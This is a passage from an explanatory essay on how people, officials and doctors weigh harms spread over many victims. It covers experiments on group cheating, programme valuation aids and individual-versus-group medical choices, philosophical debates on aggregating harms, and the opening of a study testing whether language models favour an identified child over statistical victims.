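| 1 | 142 | 10.82 | 11.49 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 12.32 | – | 12.11 |
| 3 | 109 | 10.62 | 11.57 | 10.84 |

Students claimed more successes against four opponents than against one, but only when they had to work out the individual losses themselves. Amir and colleagues think that when each person's share of the loss is vague, people can excuse themselves by thinking that nobody will lose much. Dividing 8 shekels by four is easy, so the students either did not bother or preferred not to know. Students who described themselves as analytical thinkers tended to cheat groups more.

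The two studies give only limited evidence that people cheat groups more, and it is weaker than the reported *p*-values suggest. Amir and colleagues report *p*-values of .028 and .047 for the difference between one opponent and four with only the total stated. Both come from models that also include the students' thinking styles and the interactions between thinking style and type of opponent, so the estimate for type of opponent need not be the average difference. A plain comparison of the averages, using the published standard deviations, gives *p*-values of about .09 and .14. Combining the two studies gives a *p*-value of about .03, for a difference of roughly three quarters of a coin toss.

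The claim that stating the individual loss closes the gap has less support. Students in Study 2 cheated more than those in Study 1 whoever their opponent was, so comparing the two studies provides little evidence for it. Study 3 tested the claim directly, but the difference between 11.57 and 10.84 was not significant even in the paper's own model.

If the claim is nevertheless right, students who knew the individual loss cheated four people about as much as they cheated one. Amir and colleagues regard this as an improvement, and for each member of the group it is. But each lie took four times as much in total from four people as from one, and the students apparently did not mind. Stating the loss per person may remove an excuse for treating groups worse than individuals without making people consider the number of victims.

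### What was at stake, and what was on the screen

The sums in Munich were small. Students earned about €10 on average, including €4 for taking part, and a payer in the simplest game with forty payers lost an average of €1.70 out of €7.50. But that was nearly a quarter of what the payer had, so the harm was spread less thinly than an extra dollar on a bill. The payers were also anonymous fellow students, and someone who had to face the people paying, or answer to them later, might choose differently.

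With forty payers, a student's choice also had only about one chance in 500 of taking effect, a much smaller chance than with one payer. People who know that their choice will probably not count may take less care over it, or may try to look generous at little cost. Schumacher and colleagues checked this with the dictator games, in which the payers lose nothing and the odds differ in the same way. Giving did not change with the size of the group, so the odds probably do not explain the result.

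A more serious limitation is that all the participants were students, because the mix of types varies even among students. Only 8 per cent of the Munich students came closest to the efficiency type, compared with 22 per cent in an earlier American experiment with economics students. Accountants might attend more to the total, and the share of people who ignore group size could be well below two thirds. Both experiments on group size also come from the same team, although the second found the same main pattern with different numbers of payers.

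For each possible choice, the screen in Munich showed students the payoffs of the decider, the receiver, each payer and the whole group. With forty payers in the simplest game, the group's payoff was 620 tokens if the decider provided nothing and 503 if the decider provided three units, yet students chose about three units. Because every student saw the group's total, the experiment can't show whether seeing it changed their choices. The screen also showed what the group would have left, which is less striking than a line saying that the payers will lose 120 tokens so that one person can gain three.

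Letting people compare groups of different sizes may help more than showing them a total. In an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, people decided how much to give to groups of various sizes. His estimates imply that forty recipients counted for about as much as twelve, whereas forty payers counted for little more than one in Munich, where each student saw either one payer or forty. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that people who see the number change try to respond to it consistently. The comparison is loose because Andreoni's participants were handing out benefits rather than losses, but it agrees with what Kogut and Ritov found when students saw the single child and the group together.

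## Officials and doctors who decide for others

Most participants in these experiments were students, shoppers and online volunteers, who rarely have to decide what a public programme is worth. People whose job is to approve programmes might do better, since they have practice and may have to justify their decisions. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested US federal employees whose jobs involve producing or interpreting evidence about programmes, or deciding which to fund.

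Toma and Bell invited 1,469 officials to take a survey in 2021, and 191 officials from 22 agencies completed it. The study's registration, *Understanding and Improving Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Bell and Toma, 2021), lists a planned sample of 500 and a final count of 192. The officials were senior, most commonly at grade 14 on a 15-grade pay scale. Toma and Bell found most of them through the staff in charge of evidence at each agency. These volunteers probably pay more attention to figures than the average official.

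### Four versions of a child-care programme

Each official judged six invented programmes. For each one, they read a sentence on its purpose and three bullet points on how many people it would reach, what it would change for them and how long the effect would last. One programme offered child care to single mothers at college. Its strongest version reached 800,000 mothers and raised the share who earned a degree by 6 percentage points, an effect that lasted five years. Each of the other versions weakened one of these features.

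Toma and Bell multiplied the features to get a single measure of impact in person-years. For the strongest version, this was 800,000 × 0.06 × 5, or 240,000. Some versions only improved an intermediate outcome, such as staying enrolled with passing grades. Their descriptions included the share of people affected who would go on to the final outcome, here 1 in 100, and Toma and Bell multiplied by that share as well.

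| Version | Mothers reached | What rises by 6 points | Duration | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 800,000 | Earning a degree | 5 years | 240,000 |
| Shorter effect | 800,000 | Earning a degree | One semester | 24,000 |
| Intermediate outcome | 800,000 | Staying enrolled with passing grades | 5 years | 2,400 |
| Fewer people | 800 | Earning a degree | 5 years | 240 |

The strongest version of every programme had 1,000 times the impact of the weakest, but the feature that made the most difference varied by programme. Officials saw one version at random and chose the highest cost at which they would recommend funding it. The options ranged from "less than $1,000" to $1 billion.

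### Ten times the impact, twice the money

Without any help, the officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, so ten times the impact multiplied the valuation by only about 2.1, and a hundred times the impact multiplied it by about 4.6. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey, gives a 90 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.45. It also states that 100 per cent more impact raised the valuation by 33 per cent, which is slightly too high, because doubling the impact at this elasticity adds about 26 per cent.

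Toma and Bell gave a similar survey to a representative sample of 500 Americans and found an elasticity of 0.21, meaning that a hundred times the impact multiplied the valuation by about 2.6. The officials' elasticity was higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .147).

The results for the separate features are less flattering to the officials:

| Feature | Elasticity, officials | Elasticity, public |
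|---|---|---|
| Duration of the effect | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Number of people reached | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Type of outcome | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The officials responded more than the public to how long an effect lasted and whether it was the one that mattered, but there was no sign that they responded more to how many people it reached. They valued a programme about three times as much when it reached a hundred times as many people. The estimates are too imprecise to show that they responded less to this than the public did.

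A tight budget is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Atlanta shoppers, because the officials could spend up to $1 billion of a department's money. They may still have had reasons to value a small programme almost as highly as a large one. For example, launching any new programme may help an official's career, regardless of how many people benefit.

### Two ways of helping

Each official judged two programmes without help and two with each of two aids, in random order. One aid showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other was an "impact calculator", which converted every price on the list into a yearly cost per person who benefited. For example, if an official considered paying $3 million for the child-care programme, the calculator would show $12.50 per person for the strongest version and $12,500 for the version that reached only 800 mothers.

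Taken together, the aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20. When Toma and Bell estimated the effects separately, the side-by-side display added 0.26 and the calculator added 0.20. The combined figure comes from a different regression, so it is not the average of the two. The public also saw a version with both aids on the same screen.

| | Elasticity | Valuation for 10 times the impact | Valuation for 100 times the impact |
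|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| Officials, calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times | 11.5 times |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 15.1 times |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Public, calculator | 0.38 | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| Public, side by side | 0.46 | 2.9 times | 8.3 times |
| Public, both aids | 0.60 | 4.0 times | 15.8 times |

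These are large improvements for such simple changes, and members of the public given both aids did better than officials given neither. But even the best result is still far from giving 100 times the money for 100 times the impact.

The elasticity also doesn't show a weakness of the side-by-side display, which always paired the strongest version of a programme with one of the weaker ones. The officials noticed which version was better and priced it higher, but they didn't take in how much better it was, and made less of a distinction between a version with a tenth of the impact and one with a thousandth.

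Officials may also have inferred from the display what answer was expected. Toma and Bell doubt this, because the officials didn't know which screens were the comparison condition or how far their prices ought to differ. But an official who sees two programmes that are identical except for one number can guess that the question is about that number. This objection applies less to the calculator, since officials saw only one programme at a time. It still showed them the cost per person, which may have led them to think that this was the right thing to care about.

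In the larger public sample, seeing two versions together made people respond more to the number of people and the duration, while the calculator clearly made them respond more only to the duration and the type of outcome. Using both aids made people respond more to all three. For a harm spread over a million people, the evidence is therefore stronger for the side-by-side display than for the calculator.

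Officials who had used either aid were no more sensitive to impact when they next judged a programme without help, and the same was true of the public. Toma and Bell therefore recommend building the aids into the documents officials read, instead of using them for training. They also suggest that an agency should decide on several proposals on the same day.

### Difficult, or unimportant?

Toma and Bell conclude that much of the low elasticity arises because it is hard to turn three unfamiliar quantities into a sum of money. Indifference as an explanation fits badly with the effect of the calculator, which used only information already in the description. If officials did not care how many people a programme helped, they would have had little reason to change their price after seeing the cost per person.

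They describe this with a simple model. An official begins with a rough idea, *p*, of what such a programme usually achieves, then reads that its impact is *m*. The official treats the impact as

λ*m* + (1 − λ)*p*

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the official takes the evidence at face value, and if it is 0, the official ignores it. When λ is somewhere in between, weak programmes seem better than they are and strong ones seem worse. An aid that makes the evidence easier to use raises λ.

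The aids lowered the valuations of weak programmes but left those of the strongest about the same, whereas under the model they should have raised the valuations of strong ones. This would make sense if the officials already had a very good programme roughly in mind. Briscese and List, in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, found similar optimism among policymakers, who expected too much of a widely used programme that a large field experiment had shown to be ineffective, but lowered their opinion of it when they saw the evidence. Officials are not always too hopeful, though. In another study, cited by Toma and Bell, policy practitioners predicted smaller effects than academics did.

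Low effort is another possible explanation, since nobody was paid for a good answer. To test this, Toma and Bell asked 250 other members of the public to predict the most common answer, and paid them 20 cents for each correct prediction. These predictions had an elasticity of 0.16, and the two aids raised it by about as much as before. This is evidence against low effort, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who expects others to answer carelessly should predict careless answers.

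The same 250 people also said how much a valuation *should* rise when a programme has ten times the impact. The most common answer and the median were both tenfold. They expected other people's valuations to rise about ninefold. So most of them accepted the proportional standard and thought people nearly met it, even though they had just seen for themselves how hard the task was. Nobody put this question to the officials, who may have had political or practical reasons to reject the standard.

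### Which officials did better

Officials who felt more certain of their answers responded more to impact. Each additional 10 points of certainty, on a scale from 0 to 100, was associated with an elasticity about 0.06 higher. This suggests that the officials who struggled knew it. More officials felt surer with the aids than felt less sure, by 41 per cent to 14 for the side-by-side display and 46 per cent to 13 for the calculator. Among the public, certainty did not predict sensitivity to impact, but people who did better on a short numeracy test were more sensitive, however certain they felt.

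The evidence on experience is mixed. Officials who judged programmes from their own policy area had an elasticity about 0.19 higher than other officials. But they were not assigned to these programmes at random, so they may have differed in other ways. Higher pay grades and more self-reported experience with evidence were associated with slightly higher elasticities, but either result could be due to chance. An index that combined all three was a strong predictor of elasticity (*p* < .001), but Toma and Bell had not planned it in advance. Time spent on the questions made no difference.

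The most sensitive quarter of officials raised their valuations roughly in proportion to impact, while the least sensitive quarter valued programmes almost equally even when their impact differed a thousandfold. But Toma and Bell sorted people by only six answers each, and some will have landed in the top or bottom quarter by luck, so the real spread among officials must be narrower.

The survey recorded first impressions. The median official finished it in 23 minutes, while a real funding decision can take months and involve many colleagues. In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, the economist Markus Goldstein also points out that the experiment left out politics.

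### What goes into the calculation

A more recent experiment did include politics. For *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 local government employees tables comparing two programmes on 15 points, including politics, in November 2025. They varied each point at random and asked which programme, if either, the employees would recommend. The sample is not representative, since fewer than 1 per cent of those emailed responded.

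| Difference between programmes | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 points (could be chance) |

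Officials therefore do respond to the size of an effect when they can compare two programmes. But they mostly ignored whether the effect was real, and gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. Spohn and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which officials judged the evidence for a programme more trustworthy because the reported effect was large (*d* = 0.33).

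Across the scenarios, officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than when they saw it in percentage points or standard deviations. In one scenario, a city had an eviction rate of 6 per cent, and the standard deviation among similar cities was 3 points. A programme that lowered the rate to 4.5 per cent could be described as reducing evictions by 25 per cent, by 1.5 percentage points or by half a standard deviation.

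The tables did not vary the number of people a programme would reach, so they cannot show whether officials respond to it. They do show a risk of using an impact calculator. The calculator multiplies whatever figures someone enters, and an official who sees the resulting cost per person may not ask whether those figures came from a focus group of 20 people.

The choice of features can also mislead. In the child-care example, the calculator would give the programme a tenth of the value if its effect lasted a semester instead of five years, even though graduates keep their degrees. Toma and Bell have a similar worry, and found a hint, too weak to rely on (*p* = .109), that the aids made officials respond more to duration in programmes where it mattered less.

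More importantly, either aid can include an effect only after someone has noticed it and estimated its size. Toma and Bell's programmes all came with their benefits listed and measured, and none had a listed harm. If the child-care programme made some mothers lose another benefit, an official would still see the same cost per person. Neither aid would show a harm that was missing from an AI agent's summary of its plan.

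### One patient or a thousand

Doctors treat one patient at a time, but the guidelines they follow come from studies of large groups. In 1990, the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that doctors and students often made different decisions when a medical case described a single patient than when it described a group of comparable patients. In one case, students were more likely to recommend a treatment that carried some risk for one woman with a blood condition than for many such women. The difference corresponds to a *d* of about 0.42, not far below the conventional medium effect size.

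Later researchers mostly did not find this difference. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) repeated the case of the blood condition with members of the public. They had enough participants to detect a difference as large as the original, but the difference they found was small (*d* of about 0.12) and not significant. When they improved the wording of the possible answers, people were slightly more willing to recommend the treatment for the group, the reverse of the original result. Redelmeier and Tversky had asked doctors about other cases, so this replication does not directly test the result for doctors. But in 1994, Hux, Levinton and Naylor found that doctors were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a guideline.

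A later experiment compared 69 doctors and advanced medical students with 99 undergraduates. Participants ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, either for one patient or for a thousand. All the vaccines did more good than harm on average, but they could cause reactions twice as bad as the flu. On a scale where 10 was worst, the no-vaccine option ranked about 8.4 on average for one patient and 8.2 for a thousand, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors and medical students did not differ reliably from the undergraduates. Yet undergraduates who had ranked the options for one patient tended to predict that the no-vaccine option would look worse if they were treating a thousand.

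If a treatment offers every patient the same chances, giving it to a thousand people multiplies both the benefits and the harms by a thousand. Someone who counts every patient equally should therefore make the same decision for one patient as for a thousand, and so should someone who thinks only about a single typical patient. Because both ways of thinking lead to the same choice in these experiments, the results are not evidence that people ignore numbers. The two kinds of people would give different answers if asked how much the treatment was worth in total, which is what Toma and Bell asked about their programmes.

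People do change their minds about a gamble for money when they can repeat it. The economist Paul Samuelson had a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but was willing to take the bet 100 times. Each bet gains $50 on average, and the chance of losing money overall after 100 bets is less than 1 in 2,000. In 1992, Redelmeier and Tversky found that doctors and students were likewise more willing to recommend a risky treatment for chronic knee pain if the same patient would have it repeatedly.

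The difference may be that a person's gains can make up for their own losses. In later experiments, people thought it less appropriate to add up results across patients than across repeated bets by one person. Suppose that a treatment gives five patients ten more years of life each and shortens the lives of five others by two years each. The net gain is 40 years, but the patients who lost two years receive none of it. Analysts who work out whether a treatment is cost-effective still add up the years across patients.

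## Is discounting dispersed harm a mistake? Two thought experiments

Anyone who says that people give a dispersed harm too little weight assumes that it has a correct weight. Cost-effectiveness analysts find that weight by adding up everyone's losses. Many philosophers think that some losses should not be added up in this way. If they are right, some experimental subjects who ignored the number of victims were not making a mistake.

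### A football match and an injured man

The best-known example comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, in a passage quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match will last another hour, but Jones's injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

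His reason comes from contractualism, the theory that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can object only to how a principle would affect their own lives. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. Nobody experiences the combined disappointment of all the viewers, so nobody can base an objection on it.

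Bertram doubts that most people would share Scanlon's judgment. Ben, a commenter on Bertram's post, makes the more useful objection that Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit. Someone who thinks preventing harm matters more than providing enjoyment might free Jones and still believe in adding up harms, so a better test would have harms on both sides.

### The harmless torturers

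In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on their victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

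Parfit thinks each torturer still acts as wrongly as before. One explanation is that each adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to as much pain as a large amount for one person. This assumes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit defends the assumption with an argument from a similar case about thirsty men. If pain could not get worse unnoticed, the pain after one turn would be no worse than at the start, the pain after two turns would be no worse than after one, and so on. The severe pain at the end would then be no worse than the mild pain at the beginning, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that people can be slightly wrong about how bad their own pain is.

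Another explanation is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that causes agony. The two explanations give different answers about a torturer who comes to work alone, finds the victims already in pain from natural causes, and presses the button once. He adds as much pain as before, but he is no longer part of a group. Parfit was inclined to think that this torturer acts wrongly, but preferred the group explanation because fewer people would dispute it. He changed his mind in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he writes that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

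Such harms also occur outside thought experiments. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, points to the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal. These accidents killed some people and made others ill, and they are also said to have had slight, imperceptible effects on many more.

Each of the torturers' victims ends up in agony and so has an objection as strong as Jones's, whereas no football viewer loses more than 15 minutes. Parfit's case is a reason to add up tiny harms to the same person. It doesn't refute Scanlon, whose case is about adding up harms to different people.

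Repetition can turn a case of small losses to many people into a case of large losses to many people. Suppose a rule takes a dollar from each of a million people whenever this would spare one of them a loss of $10,000. After one use, nobody has much to complain about. After 10,000 uses, each for a different person, everyone has paid $10,000 and only one person in a hundred has been spared a loss of that size. That person has broken even, and the other 99 are $10,000 poorer. So a contractualist has reason to reject the rule even without adding up losses across people. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) stresses that people can object to the general effects of living under a principle, not only to its effects in a single case.

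### Headaches and a human life

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends full aggregation, the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. He argues that consequentialists, who judge actions by how good or bad their results are, should accept that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent some enormous number of mild, hour-long headaches.

He argues for this with a chain of comparisons. One death is less bad than the severe mutilation of a large enough number of people. Those mutilations are less bad than a still larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on down through broken and sprained ankles to headaches. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C), one death is better than some number of headaches. To avoid this conclusion, a consequentialist must give up transitivity or find a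 step at which no number of the smaller harms can outweigh the larger one. Norcross doubts that anyone can honestly believe one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that the argument relies on a false assumption. The argument needs more than the claim that, for any harm, enough instances of some lesser harm can outweigh it. The steps from one harm to the next might keep shrinking and never reach a headache, just as someone who always walks half the remaining distance to a door never reaches it. Norcross's list of injuries makes a short chain plausible but does not prove that one exists.

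Norcross also compares the headaches with speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, but most people think the government has no duty to impose one, even though the only benefit of driving faster is convenience. Carlson finds the analogy dubious. One obvious difference is that a government that declines to impose the limit is not killing anyone. In reply to this kind of objection, Norcross imagines a man called Fred who has the only cure for a town's daily headaches. While hurrying for the train, Fred sees a baby drowning in a pond. If he saves the baby, he will miss the train and the headaches will go uncured. Most people think he must save the baby however many headaches he could have prevented, so the resistance to adding up headaches does not depend on an objection to killing. Nor does it depend on the difference between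 harms and lost benefits, since both the baby and the townspeople would suffer harm.

Norcross (1998) gives another argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because that risk will kill five of them on average. But people often run small risks to get rid of a headache, for example by driving to a pharmacy. If it is better for five million people to run the risk than to have a headache all day, one death is also better than five million such headaches. The weak point is that people who drive to the pharmacy take the risk to cure their own headaches, while someone who dies to cure other people's headaches gets nothing in return.

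The main objection to full aggregation is that it allows enough trivial harms to outweigh terrible ones, even if, as Hart points out in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, the trivial harms are only fleeting itches. Many people find that absurd. However, people who offer about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 may be poor judges of how bad a billion headaches would be, so the intuition against full aggregation could be a case of scope insensitivity. The experiments cannot show that it is, because someone can understand how large a billion is and still think the number is irrelevant.

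### One person at a time

Those who reject aggregation argue that because people lead separate lives, one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. In *One by one*, Steuwer argues that we should therefore consider each person's point of view separately. Hare (2009) disagrees and defends trade-offs between different lives in *The ethics of morphing*. His argument relies on sequences of possible situations in which one person gradually turns into another.

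The main objection to rejecting aggregation entirely is that numbers plainly matter when the harms are similar. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) imagines a principle that requires doctors to give one person 20 more years of life instead of giving a thousand others five more years each. The one person gains the most, but it is hard to believe that the thousand have no reasonable objection. Rejecting aggregation is a problem even when the harms are equal. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five from the rising tide, comparing only the strongest objection on each side produces a tie.

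Scanlon now thinks he was mistaken to compare people's reasons only in pairs. The stranger who is alone must consider the reasons of all five others, and the reasons one person must consider add up in the ordinary way. For example, a father may have two reasons to go home early: his wife wants help, and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice. Together these reasons may outweigh his reason to stay at work, even if neither would alone. Similarly, the reason of one of the five strangers balances the single stranger's equal reason, and the reasons of the other four settle the decision in favor of the five. This explanation depends on the reasons being equal, so it does not show that millions of viewers could outweigh Jones.

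### When a harm is too small to compete

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, develops an intermediate position that owes much to the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. But they would save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle for reaching both judgments works as follows, according to *On Limited Aggregation*:

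- Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
- A claim is stronger if the person would gain more from the help, or would be worse off without it.
- A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
- We should satisfy the greatest total of the claims that count.

In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) argues that we should ignore small claims because a person's claim counts only if we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can understand why someone would want to avoid being bedridden for life even if a stranger died as a result, but it is much harder to sympathise with a fan who wants Jones to keep suffering until the match ends.

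The main difficulty is that adding people to both sides can reverse the decision in a strange way. Suppose that a claim to keep one's life has strength 100, a claim to keep an arm 40, and a claim to keep a finger 10. Suppose also that a claim counts if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim competing with it.

| Who needs help | Group A | Group B | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
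| 5 people would lose an arm; 30 would lose a finger | 5 × 40 = 200 | 30 × 10 = 300 | B |
| One dying person joins A, and two join B | 200 + 100 = 300 | 2 × 100 = 200 | A |

The rule switched from saving Group B to saving Group A, even though Group B had gained more, because it disregards fingers once a life is at stake in the other group. The philosopher Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation cannot avoid such reversals, a problem he calls a "fatal dilemma". Hart replies that it is neither fatal nor a dilemma. Even if Hart is right, anyone who uses such a rule must accept that whether a finger counts depends on who else needs help.

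### How large a discount?

A dollar usually matters less to someone who has more money, and full aggregation can take this into account. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which losing half of one's money is equally bad however much one started with.

Suppose utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, and a person with $100,000 loses $50,000. Their utility falls by ln(100,000) − ln(50,000), or 0.693 units. If a million such people lose 5 cents each, the total loss is also $50,000, but each person loses only about 0.0000005 units of utility, or 0.5 units in total. The dispersed loss is therefore 28 per cent less bad than the concentrated one, which justifies some discounting but not ignoring the total.

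The size of the discount depends on how quickly the value of money falls and how close the single person comes to ruin:

| Utility of wealth *w* | Discount if the single loss is $50,000 | Discount if the single loss is $99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of *w* | 15% | 45% |
| Logarithm of *w* | 28% | 79% |
| −1/*w* | 50% | 99% |

The table again compares a loss borne by one person who has $100,000 with the same total loss shared among a million such people. If the single person loses half their money, even the steepest curve only halves the weight of the dispersed harm. In the Munich games, forty payers counted for about as much as 1.2 payers, a discount of 97 per cent after allowing for the diminishing value of money.

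Measuring losses in logarithmic utility instead of dollars hardly changes the comparison between one customer losing $10,000 and a million customers losing a dollar each. If everyone starts with $100,000, the utility losses are 0.105 and 10 units, so the dispersed loss is about 95 times as bad, compared with 100 times in dollars. The single loss would be worse only if it left that customer with less than about 45 cents.

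Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues (2015) note in *Scope insensitivity* that if the same reasoning applied to saving lives, concern for each person would fall as the number of people rose. But the curve describes how much money is worth to the person who has it, so it does not apply to lives.

### Grave losses behind a small average

These calculations assume that everyone in the large group loses the same amount, which is rarely true. Suppose the extra dollar makes one customer in 10,000 miss a rent payment, which costs each of them another $5,000. These hundred people lose an additional $500,000 between them, but the average loss across all customers rises only from $1 to $1.50. A reader who sees only the average may dismiss the harm as trivial, although a hundred people have losses large enough to be weighed against the $10,000 loss even under limited aggregation.

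A similar problem arises with risks. *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* points out that analysts usually assume a project changes everyone's risk by a similar small amount, although risks differ from person to person. Information about those differences partly determines whether the people affected are statistical or identified, and it can change the result of the analysis.

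Small risks can also add up to large ones. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, and the world's reactors have 100,000 such components, there will be a catastrophe about every ten days. A dose of radiation too small to notice may likewise give someone cancer years later, which is a serious harm even if nobody can trace the cause.

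### Does it matter whether we can point to the victim?

Some philosophers think an identified person has a special claim on us. Hare (2014), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from the observation that we owe some obligations to particular people. If I feed you contaminated food, I act wrongly and I also wrong you. When a risk will kill someone but we cannot say whom, it is less clear whom we would wrong by ignoring it.

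Suppose that a mining company can pay either to rescue one trapped miner or to make a mine safer for a thousand others. The safety work would cut each miner's risk of death by half a percentage point, preventing five deaths on average. An *ex ante* view judges each person's claim by their prospects at the time of the decision. On this view, the trapped miner has the strongest claim, because the rescue would save that miner's life, while the safety work would only slightly reduce the risk to each of the others. If we compare these claims one by one, we should rescue the trapped miner. Johann Frick has defended a view of this kind, though he does not think it is the whole of morality.

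Favouring the identified victim means that five people die instead of one. Cohen and colleagues say that favouring identified people leads societies to spend money on treatment after the event instead of on prevention. Tomi Francis objects that the *ex ante* view gives "an implausible degree of priority" to identified victims. Francis also rejects the usual alternative, judging only by how things turn out, because it fails to respect the separateness of persons. Francis concludes that we should sometimes protect a large number of people from a small risk of serious harm instead of saving a few people from the same harm for certain.

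Norcross denies that identification matters at all. He imagines that an accident has killed nearly everyone in New York. In one version, the governor has the survivors rounded up, records their names and has them killed. In another, he orders a hydrogen bomb dropped on the city, so nobody will ever know who had survived the accident. The second order is no less wrong than the first. Norcross also imagines a computer that will pick one of two condemned prisoners at random and save him. An official unplugs it, and both prisoners die. One more person dies than would have otherwise, although there is no fact about which prisoner the computer would have saved.

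These examples show that not knowing the victims is no excuse for killing them, but not that it would be wrong to give a little extra weight to someone who is already in danger. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* notes that people often think they have a stronger obligation to help an identified person, in addition to feeling more sympathy. That belief may be mistaken, but it is not simply a failure to notice the statistical victims.

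Hare (2016) argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* that we may do whatever is expectedly best for everybody. In the transmitter room case, if ten million fans knew before the match that one of them, chosen by lot, would be in Jones's place, each would face a one-in-ten-million chance of an hour of shocks. That is about a third of a millisecond of pain each, on average. Most fans would probably accept that risk to avoid missing 15 minutes of the match, so waiting to rescue Jones would be expectedly best for everybody. Scanlon's defenders can answer that there was no lottery, and that Jones is already suffering when the rescuers decide.

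### Which answers were mistakes?

Some of the responses in these experiments are mistakes on every view. Students gave more support to saving 98 per cent of 150 lives than to saving all 150, although saving 98 per cent means three more deaths and benefits no one. The Atlanta shoppers offered less for a programme against oil spills than for a smaller programme included in it. Valuing eight children's lives *less* than one child's would also be a mistake, but the evidence that people do this is weak.

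The cholera camps are harder to judge. Both programmes save the same number of people, but if nobody knows who will be saved, each resident of the small camp has a much better chance of rescue than each resident of the large one. Someone who holds the *ex ante* view therefore has a reason to choose the small camp, although this may not have been the students' reason.

When people's claims are similar in size, ignoring the number of people is a mistake under both full and limited aggregation. Officials who valued a child-care programme only about three times as much when it reached a hundred times as many mothers cannot say that the additional mothers had smaller claims, though they may have had practical reasons for their answers. In the simplest Munich game, each payer lost as much as the receiver gained. The receiver was poorer and so had a somewhat stronger claim, but hardly one strong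 enough to outweigh forty others. Only someone who compares people strictly one by one could defend ignoring the other payers, and Scanlon has now abandoned that method.

Limited aggregation offers a better defence of discounting dispersed harm when each loss is tiny. A person who spares one customer a $10,000 loss by taking a dollar from each of a million others makes a mistake under full aggregation, but not if a dollar is too small to count against a $10,000 loss. This defence covers only a single decision, because if the same people must pay repeatedly, their losses may eventually become large enough to count.

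## Whether language models share these tendencies

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of the summaries that people read before making decisions and help choose which cases people see. If a model favours a named victim over a crowd, its summaries could pass that preference on. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 models in ten experiments, most adapted from the donation studies, and collected 51,955 usable answers. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

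### Sixteen models read about Rokia

In a test with no real money, each model read that it had just earned $5 for a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It then read either the letter about Rokia (or a similar one about another African child) or the figures for the food crisis.

In the first experiment, the models gave the child $4.06 on average and the statistical victims $3.79, a *d* of 0.223. Raiyan compares this with the *d* of about 0.1 that Lee and Feeley found for people, and concludes that the effect is twice as large in models.

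But the models differed greatly from one another. Eight of the 16 gave reliably more to the child, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave reliably more to the statistical victims. Two others gave the full $5 every time, and the remaining four showed no reliable difference.

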